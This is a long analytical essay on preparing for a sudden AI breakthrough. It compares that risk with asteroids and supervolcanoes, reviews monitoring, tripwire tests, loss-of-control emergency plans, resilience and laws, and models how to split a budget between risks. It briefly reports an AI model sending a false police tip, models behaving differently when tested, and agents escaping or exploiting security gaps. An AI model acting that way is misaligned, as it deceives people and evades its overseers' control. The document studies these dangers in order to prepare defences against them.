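Asteroid impacts seem random mainly because people do not know where all the asteroids are. Each one follows a path that astronomers can calculate once they have found and observed it for long enough. No known asteroid poses a meaningful threat of impact, so Nugent and colleagues point out that one could subtract the discovered share from the risk. If astronomers have found 46% of the asteroids over 140 metres, the estimated annual chance of an impact falls from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 20,000, only because people now know that many of these asteroids will miss.

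The search is far from complete. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. It had found only about 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Astronomers discovered asteroid 2019 OK, which was 60 to 130 metres across, on the day it passed between the Earth and the Moon. They found 2020 LD, which may have been larger, only after it had passed.

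The largest asteroids are easier to find. *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, says that astronomers have found more than 880 of the estimated 934 asteroids over a kilometre across.

More effort would speed up the search. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that reaching 90% would take another 30 years at the current pace. A new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, is meant to reach it within ten years of launch. It detects heat, so it can find dark asteroids and others that ground telescopes miss in the Sun's glare. Funding problems have delayed it and raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date.

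#### The 2024 YR4 alert

In late 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. By 27 January 2025 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent a formal warning to the United Nations' space office. This was the first use of a procedure more than a decade old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).

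The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose to 3.1% before further observations ruled out an impact, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*. An estimate can rise sharply shortly before it falls to zero, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed, because new observations narrow down the possible orbits. Suppose astronomers start with 1,000 equally likely orbits, ten of which hit the Earth, so the chance of impact is 1%. Better data then eliminate 700 of the misses. Ten of the remaining 300 orbits still hit, so the chance is now 3.3%. If the next observations eliminate those ten, it drops to zero.

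Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Most people expected it to be too faint to see again until 2028, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how astronomers found two brief opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. NASA (2026) used those observations to calculate that it will miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres. NASA also sees no significant danger to the Earth from it in the next century.

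If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had been on course to hit the Earth, governments would have had nearly eight years to respond. Steven Byrnes expects AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years, which is far less time.

#### Changing an asteroid's course

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed DART, a spacecraft weighing about 570 kilograms, into Dimorphos at roughly 22,500 kilometres per hour. Dimorphos is an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. Before the crash, each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*. The crash shortened this by 33 minutes.

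DART changed the asteroid's speed by only 2.6 millimetres per second, which is why early warning matters so much. Multiplying that change by time gives a shift of about 80 kilometres in one year and 1,600 kilometres in twenty. The real shift can be about three times as large, because the push also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a push that would be useless a year before impact could be enough decades earlier, at least for an asteroid that was not heading for the middle of the planet.

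A European spacecraft, Hera, has now reached Dimorphos to examine the damage. The European Space Agency presented Hera's first findings in November 2026, including a stadium-sized crater, a flattened side and a chaotic tumble. The Russian technology site iXBT reports, in *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026), that Hera found hundreds of previously unknown boulders orbiting the asteroid pair. Engineers need to understand these effects before they can predict how a different asteroid would respond.

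The method also has limits. The astronomer David Jewitt, whom Actualno quotes, says that giving an asteroid ten times as large the same small shift would take 1,000 spacecraft like DART. (An asteroid ten times as wide has roughly a thousand times the mass.)

Planetary defence is unfinished, but it has already made asteroid strikes more predictable and perhaps preventable. The fact that a catastrophe is random therefore doesn't imply that nothing can be done about it.

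### Supervolcanoes

Supereruptions are a better example than asteroid strikes of a disaster that people cannot prevent. Nobody has a proven way to stop one, and there is no equivalent of the sky surveys that can show an asteroid will miss Earth. People can still prepare by monitoring volcanoes, planning evacuations, and storing food or planning to grow cold-tolerant crops in case ash and sulphur block sunlight and ruin harvests.

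The harm an eruption does also depends on more than its size. The most severe eruption of the past two million years was at Toba, in what is now Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it. They add that the evidence does not rule out a short, severe catastrophe followed by a quick recovery.

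Someone could therefore accept that a sudden AI breakthrough is as unstoppable as a supereruption and still reject the third step of the argument for a low ranking, that nobody can do anything useful beforehand. People can sometimes reduce the harm from an event they cannot prevent. But the supervolcano comparison does not show that preparing for a breakthrough would work. Stored food helps whatever caused the bad harvest, whereas a hostile superintelligence might deliberately defeat people's preparations.

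### What people infer from the comparison

People use asteroids to argue both for and against taking AI risk seriously. Some sceptics in online debates argue that AI catastrophe is so far-fetched that a few experts should think about it, as a few track asteroids, while everyone else works on nearer problems. This is a reasonable view about how much effort the risk deserves, but it assumes that the experts can do something useful. It also understates the cost of planetary defence. The NASA Office of Inspector General found only one full-time civil servant overseeing NASA's planetary defence office in May 2025, but the office's work includes a $1.6 billion telescope.

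Other sceptics say that if someone announced that an asteroid would destroy humanity within a year, people would ask to see the telescope data, and that those who warn about AI have nothing comparable. This is a fair objection to predicting a breakthrough on a particular date, but a weaker one to looking for warning signs. Congress ordered the asteroid search because of general evidence that impacts happen, without waiting for astronomers to find an asteroid on a collision course. AI researchers have less evidence of this kind, since there has been no clear breakthrough of the relevant sort.

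Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* likens the arrival of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity to a future asteroid strike, and calls it as plausible as human evolution. It compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose ancestors also gave rise to a far more capable species. This supports the claim that such an intelligence is possible, but a possible event can still be extremely rare. For example, an asteroid over five kilometres across hits Earth about every six million years.

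Asteroids can also provide a starting estimate for AI risk. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* groups asteroids with other proposed causes of human extinction, such as exploding stars and biological weapons. The average chance of extinction from these causes is about 0.005% over fifty years. But AI could also be compared with newly dominant species, including humans, and their effect on other species. The average for that group is 6.7%, more than a thousand times higher.

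Freitas-Groff gives reasons to doubt both comparisons. AI that pursues goals may be more dangerous than an accident, so the estimate from asteroids and similar threats could be too low. But AI risk is also more speculative than those threats, which could make the estimate too high. As for the comparison with species, animals may die out for biological reasons that have no parallel in AI. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which group AI belongs to, and calling a breakthrough an asteroid strike assumes an answer to that question. (These figures cover superhuman AI in general, whether it arrives suddenly or gradually.)

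Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use natural disasters to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the argument for a low ranking. They suggest that because natural extinction risks are so small, people with limited resources may do better to work on the risks that humans create. They also say people should be cautious about dismissing some future dangers, including artificial general intelligence.

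The lack of warning is the hardest part of the second premise to reject, but the support for it comes from accounts such as Byrnes's, not from the comparison with asteroids. If he is right, a breakthrough could give less warning than the asteroid 2024 YR4 did, and people would have to do most of the useful work before they knew it was coming.

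## What can be done before a sudden breakthrough

Step 3 of the argument for a low ranking is that nobody can do anything useful about a breakthrough beforehand. Google DeepMind makes the best case for a similar claim. Its researchers prepare for dangerous AI but think that preparing for every possible breakthrough would take too many resources.

### DeepMind's planning argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that progress is smooth relative to inputs. If so, a developer can test each model, find out which safety assumptions were wrong, and correct them before building a much stronger one. The developer can also extrapolate to prepare for later risks. For example, if models look likely to be able to copy themselves to outside computers in two years, the developer has two years to make its test environments harder to escape.

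The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and each new model scores at most 20% more than the last. The developer can wait until a model scores about 83 before adding expensive protections. If a new model could score ten times as much as the last, the protections have to be in place from a score of 10. If it could score a thousand times as much, they have to be in place from 0.1, which harmless models may have passed years ago. The developer would then pay for full protection all the time, without knowing what it was protecting against. DeepMind's researchers think a company can handle a few surprises with emergency efforts, but that this is too expensive as a general strategy. At the extreme, they say, adequate protection becomes economically infeasible.

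They can tolerate sudden improvements under three conditions:

- **Not too large.** A model should not go from incapable to reliable at a task in one jump. The harms they worry about involve complex plans, which an unreliable model would probably bungle.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises should be rare enough that the company can afford to deal with each one.
- **Not too general.** If only one narrow ability jumps, the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do in practice.

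A sudden breakthrough is by definition large and general, so it does not meet two of the conditions. The Zero Energy result does not meet the first one either if it is judged by complete attacks, though it was confined to one field.

This is a good argument against trying to make one company's models safe at any level of ability, but a much weaker argument for doing nothing. Partial protection may still be worth paying for even if full protection is too expensive. The argument also covers only what a developer can do about its own models. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its patient records, for example, is better off whether the next attack uses a familiar model or a new method.

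DeepMind's researchers accept that if AI went in one step from chatbots to making all human work obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. Rethinking their approach after a paradigm change would also take time, and in Steven Byrnes's scenario they would have two years at most.

### Watching for early signs

A monitoring team could record how much computation, data and research went into each new system, use those records to predict its abilities, and investigate any system that did much better than predicted. The team would also have to watch methods that are still worse than the best language models. For example, a small program that learns a hundred times faster than similar ones would be worth investigating even if it can't yet do anything useful.

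In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plan frequent tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI that automates AI research. They think most existing tests are misleading because they use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI does much better on those. The planned tests could reveal a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but they would probably miss a new method invented by a person in a small laboratory.

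Monitoring can provide warning only if the signs last long enough for someone to see them. A team that checks every three months would check about eight times during a two-year transition. If the transition took four weeks, the chance of a check falling within it would be only about 30%.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a breakthrough has a 0.08% chance of happening each year, or about 0.4% over five years. Suppose also that the team would notice 90% of real breakthroughs but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about one alarm in 70 would then be real. With a yearly chance of 0.5%, which is roughly what the middle of Paul Christiano's range implies, it would be one in 12. Most alarms would be false in both cases, so the first response should be a modest step, such as having a second team repeat the tests. A government that shut down a laboratory at every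 alarm would soon start ignoring the alarms.

Existing monitoring has large gaps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Detection relies mainly on developers, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, and anyone can modify an openly released model without the developer seeing it.

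Even a conspicuous action by an AI can go unnoticed for a while. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Only part of that delay was time taken to notice the problem, but in the fastest scenarios the whole transition takes less than two months.

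Monitoring is also useful if progress is gradual. For example, the same records would help a government see how quickly AI is getting better at hacking.

### Commitments triggered by tests

A company can decide in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls this an if-then commitment, and the ability that triggers it a tripwire. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to delay its release or pause its development until customers could not easily get that help. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind.

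This commitment is attractive because the company doesn't have to pay for full protection until it needs it. But some protections take a long time to develop, such as security good enough to stop a determined thief with inside help from stealing a model. If a model crosses a tripwire years early, the company won't have those protections and can only stop. The promise to delay is therefore the most valuable part of the commitment in a sudden breakthrough.

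The tests also have to be hard enough. In 2024 companies mostly used easy ones, such as whether a model could answer questions about biological weapons. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but companies learn little about how dangerous a model is when it passes one. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, an AI would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If it succeeded, the company should act as though the danger were real, because no harder test would be practical. Karnofsky sees such tests partly as a backstop in case AI advances rapidly.

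A test like this could easily take weeks. It would still be useful if the company kept the model isolated in the meantime, but not if the model could escape during training or if the company had already released it.

The bigger weakness is that these frameworks may not cover a sudden breakthrough. A small group experimenting on a gaming graphics card is unlikely to have one. Karnofsky also mostly chose tripwires that might be crossed relatively soon and that resemble abilities some people already have, so a completely unfamiliar ability might not trigger any of them, though one of the six does cover AI that automates or greatly accelerates AI research. All six are at least as useful if progress is gradual, when companies have more time to prepare the protections.

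### Emergency plans for losing control

Somani and colleagues define a loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. An emergency plan specifies who must be told, who can order a shutdown, and how essential services will keep running. Planners don't need to know when the emergency will come or exactly what will cause it, which is why *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, takes its approach from counterterrorism and pandemic planning.

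Such a plan can work without any warning before the breakthrough, as long as there is some time between the first sign of trouble and the point when nobody can stop the AI. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought that if rogue AI was responsible, it might already have spread too far for an effective response. Participants therefore prioritized making essential infrastructure more resilient and writing a detailed response plan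 before any crisis. These experienced people found such measures missing when they tried to respond, but because the scenario was invented, the exercise can't show whether the measures would have worked.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Gruetzemacher concludes that the impossible cases call for investment in resilience now, so that an AI would have fewer systems to attack. These cases therefore don't prove step 3.

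#### What governments have done

Governments have started to plan. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary incident response practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence", which federal agencies now have to use for AI in general, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

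National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes. They should keep agents away from monitoring systems and place decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. If something goes wrong, they should automatically shut down the agent's activity and pause similar agents. Before restarting, they should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

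Automatic shutdown is especially relevant to a sudden breakthrough because it does not depend on a person noticing the problem. The practices also apply during training, when a breakthrough might first appear. But they are voluntary, and a laboratory that does not think it is building anything dangerous may ignore them.

A company can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did in 2026. The US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. This is encouraging for models that run on a cooperative company's computers, but it isn't evidence that anyone could withdraw a model that has copied itself elsewhere or one that anybody can download.

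It is still unclear when an AI incident should count as an emergency, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in 2025. Matthews describes the US government's six-level scale for cyber incidents in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The top level is for imminent threats to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives. Officials could use the scale for an attack by AI before they knew who or what was responsible. But an AI that had spread quietly without doing any damage might rank at the bottom, as an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, even though it would be easiest to stop at that stage.

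Countries may also have to act together at short notice. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests preparing procedures that international organisations could start without waiting for every government to agree. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) wants organisations to plan for incidents as inevitable. It points out that organisations may shut down far more than they need to if they cannot tell what an AI system has affected.

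All these plans would be useful for the accidents and cyberattacks that people expect from existing AI.

### Making society more resilient

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. Under this approach, governments would act before a disaster to limit the damage from many different shocks, including a sudden increase in what attackers can do.

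They recommend several kinds of "no regret" measures, which they expect to help however AI develops. Some protect institutions such as the free press, and others give governments more technical expertise. The most direct ones include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and encouragement for software developers to use AI for defence. Hospitals with patched computers would be better protected against today's criminals and at least some attacks by a future system. The team of five in the opening example might therefore reduce both risks with the same project.

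Narayanan and Kapoor also support measures that are harder to reconcile with the fear of a sudden breakthrough, including more competition among developers, open release of models, and several regulators instead of one. They acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who fears a breakthrough can accept the rest of the programme without accepting these measures.

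A deeper disagreement is about how quickly AI can affect the world. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but they expect the effects to take decades, because businesses and public services are slow to change how they work. That is plausible for new medicines or self-driving cars, but slow adoption offers much less protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for institutions to change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI that finds software flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers. This depends on defenders having comparable tools, and after a sudden breakthrough an attacker might be the only one with the better tool.

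The case for resilience holds even if AI improves quickly. Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and still call resilience the most neglected defence. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also published by RAND, argues for resilience because damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written jointly by people who expect much faster change and people who don't, supports independent audits, openness from developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

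Resilience is one of the few measures that could help with a breakthrough nobody saw coming, because it doesn't depend on warning. The evidence that it works comes from ordinary attacks and disasters. No one knows how much it would help against an opponent far more intelligent than people. It might help very little if that opponent could search for weaknesses the defenders had missed.

### Safety research for other kinds of AI

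DeepMind's researchers focus on safety methods that they could quickly add to current AI development. They think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they want something ready if it does. They leave out more fundamental research that could take many years, even though they think it might bring greater safety benefits. This is sensible for a company with little time, but someone else then has to do the slower work that Byrnes calls for.

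Research to prepare for a sudden breakthrough would address problems that any very capable AI might pose, such as how to give a system goals that stay safe as it becomes more intelligent, and how people can check work that they could not have done themselves. A solution that relied on a language model having learned from human text might be useless for a system that learned from scratch.

Some existing safety work could still apply after a sudden breakthrough. DeepMind's second line of defence treats an AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A company could do the same with a new kind of AI as long as it ran on ordinary computers, though the monitors might have trouble interpreting what it was doing. Restrictions designed for moderately capable systems might also fail against a superintelligence, a problem DeepMind leaves for later.

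Research can help even if a breakthrough comes without warning, but it may have to start years earlier. A paper on safer design won't help if a small team makes the breakthrough without having read it, or is too rushed to use it.

Developing safety methods for AI designs that do not yet exist is probably the measure with the weakest evidence. Nobody can test a method on a system that does not exist, and researchers could spend years on a design that nobody ever builds. They could, however, check whether a method developed for one kind of existing AI also works on a very different kind. If it did, there would be some reason to expect it to work on a new design too. If progress turned out to be gradual, methods that work across designs would still be useful, but research on one hypothetical design might be wasted.

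### Laws that make a breakthrough less likely

Legal limits could make a sudden breakthrough less likely in any given year. A government might require a licence for certain experiments, restrict access to powerful chips, or ban attempts to build superintelligence. It could pass such a law without knowing that a particular breakthrough was coming, but the law must be in force before the breakthrough happens.

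A law that takes years to pass can still help if most of the risk comes later. In the earlier example, the yearly rate starts at 1% and doubles every year, giving a five-year probability of about 27%. A law that halved the rate from the first day would lower this to about 14%. One that took three years to pass would lower it to 17%, because the last two years are the most dangerous. With a constant rate of 1%, the slower law would lower the probability only from about 5% to 4%.

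But halving the rate is a very demanding assumption. If a law halved the chances of only ten of the fifty research groups in the earlier example, the total risk would fall by a tenth. A rule that applied only above some large amount of computation would not cover Byrnes's scenario.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against "nonproliferation", or policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce the limits. If only a few companies could build advanced AI, a leak from one of them could defeat the whole policy, and outside researchers would find it harder to study the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom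 based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The practical objections to limiting AI are strongest against a permanent attempt to keep it scarce. A temporary limit could be worthwhile even if some evaded it, as long as people used the delay to prepare. But anyone who ignored the limit might work in secret, so a breakthrough could come with less warning than it would have without the limit.

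In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US specialists about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). The specialists expressed limited optimism about the measures' feasibility. Lawmakers have since taken up loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that it appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and a European code of practice.

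Lawmakers still have to decide how much evidence to wait for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to start with laws that require transparency from developers, then use what developers disclose to write stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that Amodei himself expects powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves little time for a second round of laws. The objection is even stronger for a sudden breakthrough, because the best evidence for strict rules might not exist until the breakthrough happens.

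If AI progress stays gradual, the value of legal limits depends on their design. Requiring safety tests before release would probably help whether or not a sudden breakthrough comes. A ban on advanced research could prevent some harm but would also delay medical and scientific benefits.

### Preparing institutions early

Some useful work will be impossible, or much harder, once rapid change has started. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses how to prepare for a decade in which they think AI will probably bring a century's worth of progress. They think it makes sense to leave some problems to superintelligent AI once it has been made safe, but not problems that arise before such AI can help, or those whose solutions take years to set up.

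Treaties are slow to negotiate, for example, and elections and appointments determine years ahead who will be in charge. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have a chance of being first to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources afterwards to a 20% chance of having everything. They could agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign. (Getting the winner to keep the promise is a separate problem.)

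Forethought also recommends making sure that civil servants can use the best AI tools, which is difficult in the US and UK when they work on sensitive subjects. If officials have to make a year's worth of decisions in a month, they will need help from these tools, and arranging secure access during the crisis would take time away from those decisions.

Gradual changes can be easy to ignore, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Their example is AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. Agreeing on a trigger could prevent months of argument about whether anything unusual was happening. But their example would not detect the breakthrough Byrnes describes, which could happen while people were still doing most of the research.

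They also suggest that speeding up improvements in AI software now could make a later explosion less extreme, because there would be less left to improve. This might well smooth out a feedback loop, but if the danger is that someone will stumble on a radically better method, more research now could bring that discovery forward.

Most of this preparation takes years, but it can start without warning of a particular breakthrough. Forethought argues that little would be lost if much of it turned out to be unnecessary, because better-informed officials and faster access to good advice would be useful anyway. The evidence is mostly historical. Robert F. Kennedy wrote after the Cuban Missile Crisis that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. That supports the claim that rushed decisions are worse, but nobody has tested whether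 these preparations would prevent them.

### Which measures need warning

The table sorts the measures by how much warning each needs at the time of a breakthrough. It does not count the time needed to prepare them beforehand, which may be years.

| Measure | Warning needed | Does it pay off if progress stays gradual? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Signs that last long enough to notice | Yes |
| Commitments triggered by tests | Time to test the model before it can cause harm | Yes |
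| Emergency plans | Little or none beforehand, but time to act once trouble starts | Yes |
| Resilience | None | Yes |
| Safety research for other kinds of AI | None | Partly |
| Legal limits | None | Depends on the law |
| Early institutional preparation | Little or none for agreements already in place, more for decisions during the crisis | Mostly |

Measures that need no warning apply to the widest range of scenarios, but it is unclear how much two of them would help if progress is gradual. Resilience, which also needs no warning, is useful whether progress is sudden or gradual. Monitoring and testing have clearer everyday uses, but a fast enough breakthrough could make them useless.

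Step 3, the claim that nothing useful can be done, is therefore too strong. There is good reason to expect several of these measures to reduce the harm from at least some breakthroughs, especially those that take months or come from a company already testing its models. The claim is more plausible for a small laboratory that goes from an unimpressive program to a hostile superintelligence within days. Even then, a law or safety research might have changed what the laboratory built, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is.

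## Weighing an unlikely breakthrough against likelier risks

Step 4 of the argument for a low ranking is that effort achieves more against other risks. Some preparation probably helps with at least some breakthroughs, so step 4 depends on how much good the same effort would do elsewhere. Preparing for a breakthrough could be the better use of effort even if the breakthrough is far less likely than a wave of cyberattacks.

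### The value of one more unit of effort

Suppose a risk has probability $p$ and stakes $s$, so the expected loss is $ps$ if nobody works on it. People then put in $x$ units of effort, where a unit might be one person working for a year, and this removes a fraction $f(x)$ of the expected loss. It makes no difference here whether the work makes the event less likely or less harmful. The effort saves $p\times s\times f(x)$ in total, and one more unit saves:

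$$p\times s\times f'(x)$$

The last term is the slope of $f$, or the extra fraction of the loss that the next unit removes. It usually falls as effort grows, because people take the easiest opportunities first. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of effort removes the same extra fraction. Going from 2 units to 4 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. A logarithmic curve has a slope of $k/x$, where $k$ is a constant, so:

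$$\text{value of one more unit}=\frac{p\,s\,k}{x}$$

These are the three factors from 80,000 Hours again, with $ps$ as the scale, $k$ as the tractability and $1/x$ as the neglectedness. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that multiplying the three factors gives the right answer whatever the curve looks like, so we can't judge the prospects for future work from the formula alone. Assuming logarithmic returns means also assuming that $k$ stays the same as effort grows.

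### Splitting a budget between two risks

Now suppose a funder has a fixed budget to divide between two risks that nobody else is working on. If the next unit would do more good on one risk than on the other, the funder should move some effort there. Moving it lowers the value of further units on that risk and raises their value on the other. The best split is the one at which the two values are equal:

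$$\frac{p_1s_1k_1}{x_1}=\frac{p_2s_2k_2}{x_2}\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{x_1}{x_2}=\frac{p_1s_1k_1}{p_2s_2k_2}$$

The funder should therefore split the budget in proportion to probability × stakes × $k$.

In an example with invented numbers, a trend-based risk has a 30% chance of happening in the next five years and stakes of 1, and a wildcard has a 2% chance and stakes of 10. Their expected losses are 0.3 and 0.2. If $k$ is the same for both, the trend-based risk gets 60% of the budget and the wildcard gets 40%, even though the wildcard is 15 times less likely. If $k$ is ten times lower for the wildcard, the split is about 94% to 6%. The wildcard gets nothing only if its $k$ is zero, which is the strict form of step 3.

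In practice, other people have already put effort into both risks. Suppose 100 units already go to the trend-based risk and 2 to the wildcard. The next unit is then worth $0.3k_1/100 = 0.003k_1$ on the trend-based risk and $0.2k_2/2 = 0.1k_2$ on the wildcard, so it does more good on the wildcard unless $k_2$ is below 3% of $k_1$.

Doubts about whether preparation works can be included in $k$. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that no preparation for the wildcard would help, and a 10% chance that it would help as much as work on the trend-based risk does. The wildcard's expected $k$ is then a tenth of the trend-based risk's, which is still above the 3% threshold. This person would have to be more than 97% sure that preparation is useless before sending the next unit to the trend-based risk.

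The wildcard loses its advantage as more people work on it. With equal $k$, it is the better choice until about 67 units go to it, or 6.7 units with a $k$ ten times lower. If each member of the team of five from the opening example counts as one unit, almost all of the team's effort should still go to the wildcard, but a second team should work on the trend-based risk.

The result also depends on the probability. With equal $k$, the next unit does more on the wildcard as long as its chance is above 0.06%. The 0.4% from the example of the small laboratory passes easily, but Ernest Davis's figure, less than 0.025% over five years, does not. So someone who shares Davis's view of the odds can accept all of this arithmetic and still rank the wildcard low. (The arithmetic also assumes that expected value is a good guide when probabilities are this small, which some philosophers dispute.)

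### Where logarithmic returns come from

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived logarithmic returns from ignorance about how hard a problem is. Imagine that a problem needs some fixed amount of effort to solve, and that less than this achieves nothing. Nobody knows the amount. It might be 10 units or 10,000, and each order of magnitude in between seems equally likely. The chance of having solved the problem after $z$ units is then:

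$$\frac{\ln(z/10)}{\ln(10{,}000/10)}$$

Each tenfold increase in effort raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points, and each doubling raises it by about 10. The slope is $1/(zw)$, where $w$ is the natural logarithm of the range, here 6.9. So $k$ is $1/w$, or about 0.14.

If the difficulty could span six orders of magnitude instead of three, $k$ would only halve, so uncertainty about difficulty is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in $k$ between two risks. For a gap that large, there would have to be another reason, such as a high chance that the problem has no solution or that work done today will be irrelevant to the AI that eventually arrives.

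Some evidence supports this pattern across whole fields. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a roughly straight line over time while the resources going into drug research have grown exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. But other explanations are possible, and the pattern may not hold at the start of a field. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which counted leading contributors, found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns, which diminish more slowly, in young ones. Preparation for a sudden breakthrough is a young field, so its returns may also diminish more slowly.

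Funders do not always use the logarithmic curve either. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy tends to assume a logarithmic curve for grants by default, but used a curve with a slope proportional to $1/x^{0.375}$ for the charity evaluator GiveWell. The choice of curve makes a large difference to the invented example. In the table, $k$ is the effect of the first unit of effort, and both risks follow the same curve.

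| Slope of the returns curve | Split with equal $k$ | Split if the wildcard's $k$ is ten times lower | Lowest relative $k$ at which the next unit should go to the wildcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k/x$ (logarithmic) | 60/40 | 94/6 | 3% |
| $k/x^{0.5}$ (square root) | 69/31 | 99.6/0.4 | 21% |
| $k/x^{0.375}$ | 75/25 | 99.9/0.1 | 35% |

The last column again assumes that 100 units already go to the trend-based risk and 2 to the wildcard. With the slowest-falling curve, the next unit should go to the wildcard only if its $k$ is at least a third of the trend-based risk's, compared with 3% under logarithmic returns. Most of this difference comes from the trend-based risk, where the first 100 units use up nearly all the easy opportunities under logarithmic returns but leave plenty under the other curves. So anyone who favours the wildcard because it is neglected should first check whether work on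 the trend-based risk has become less productive.

### When a little effort achieves nothing

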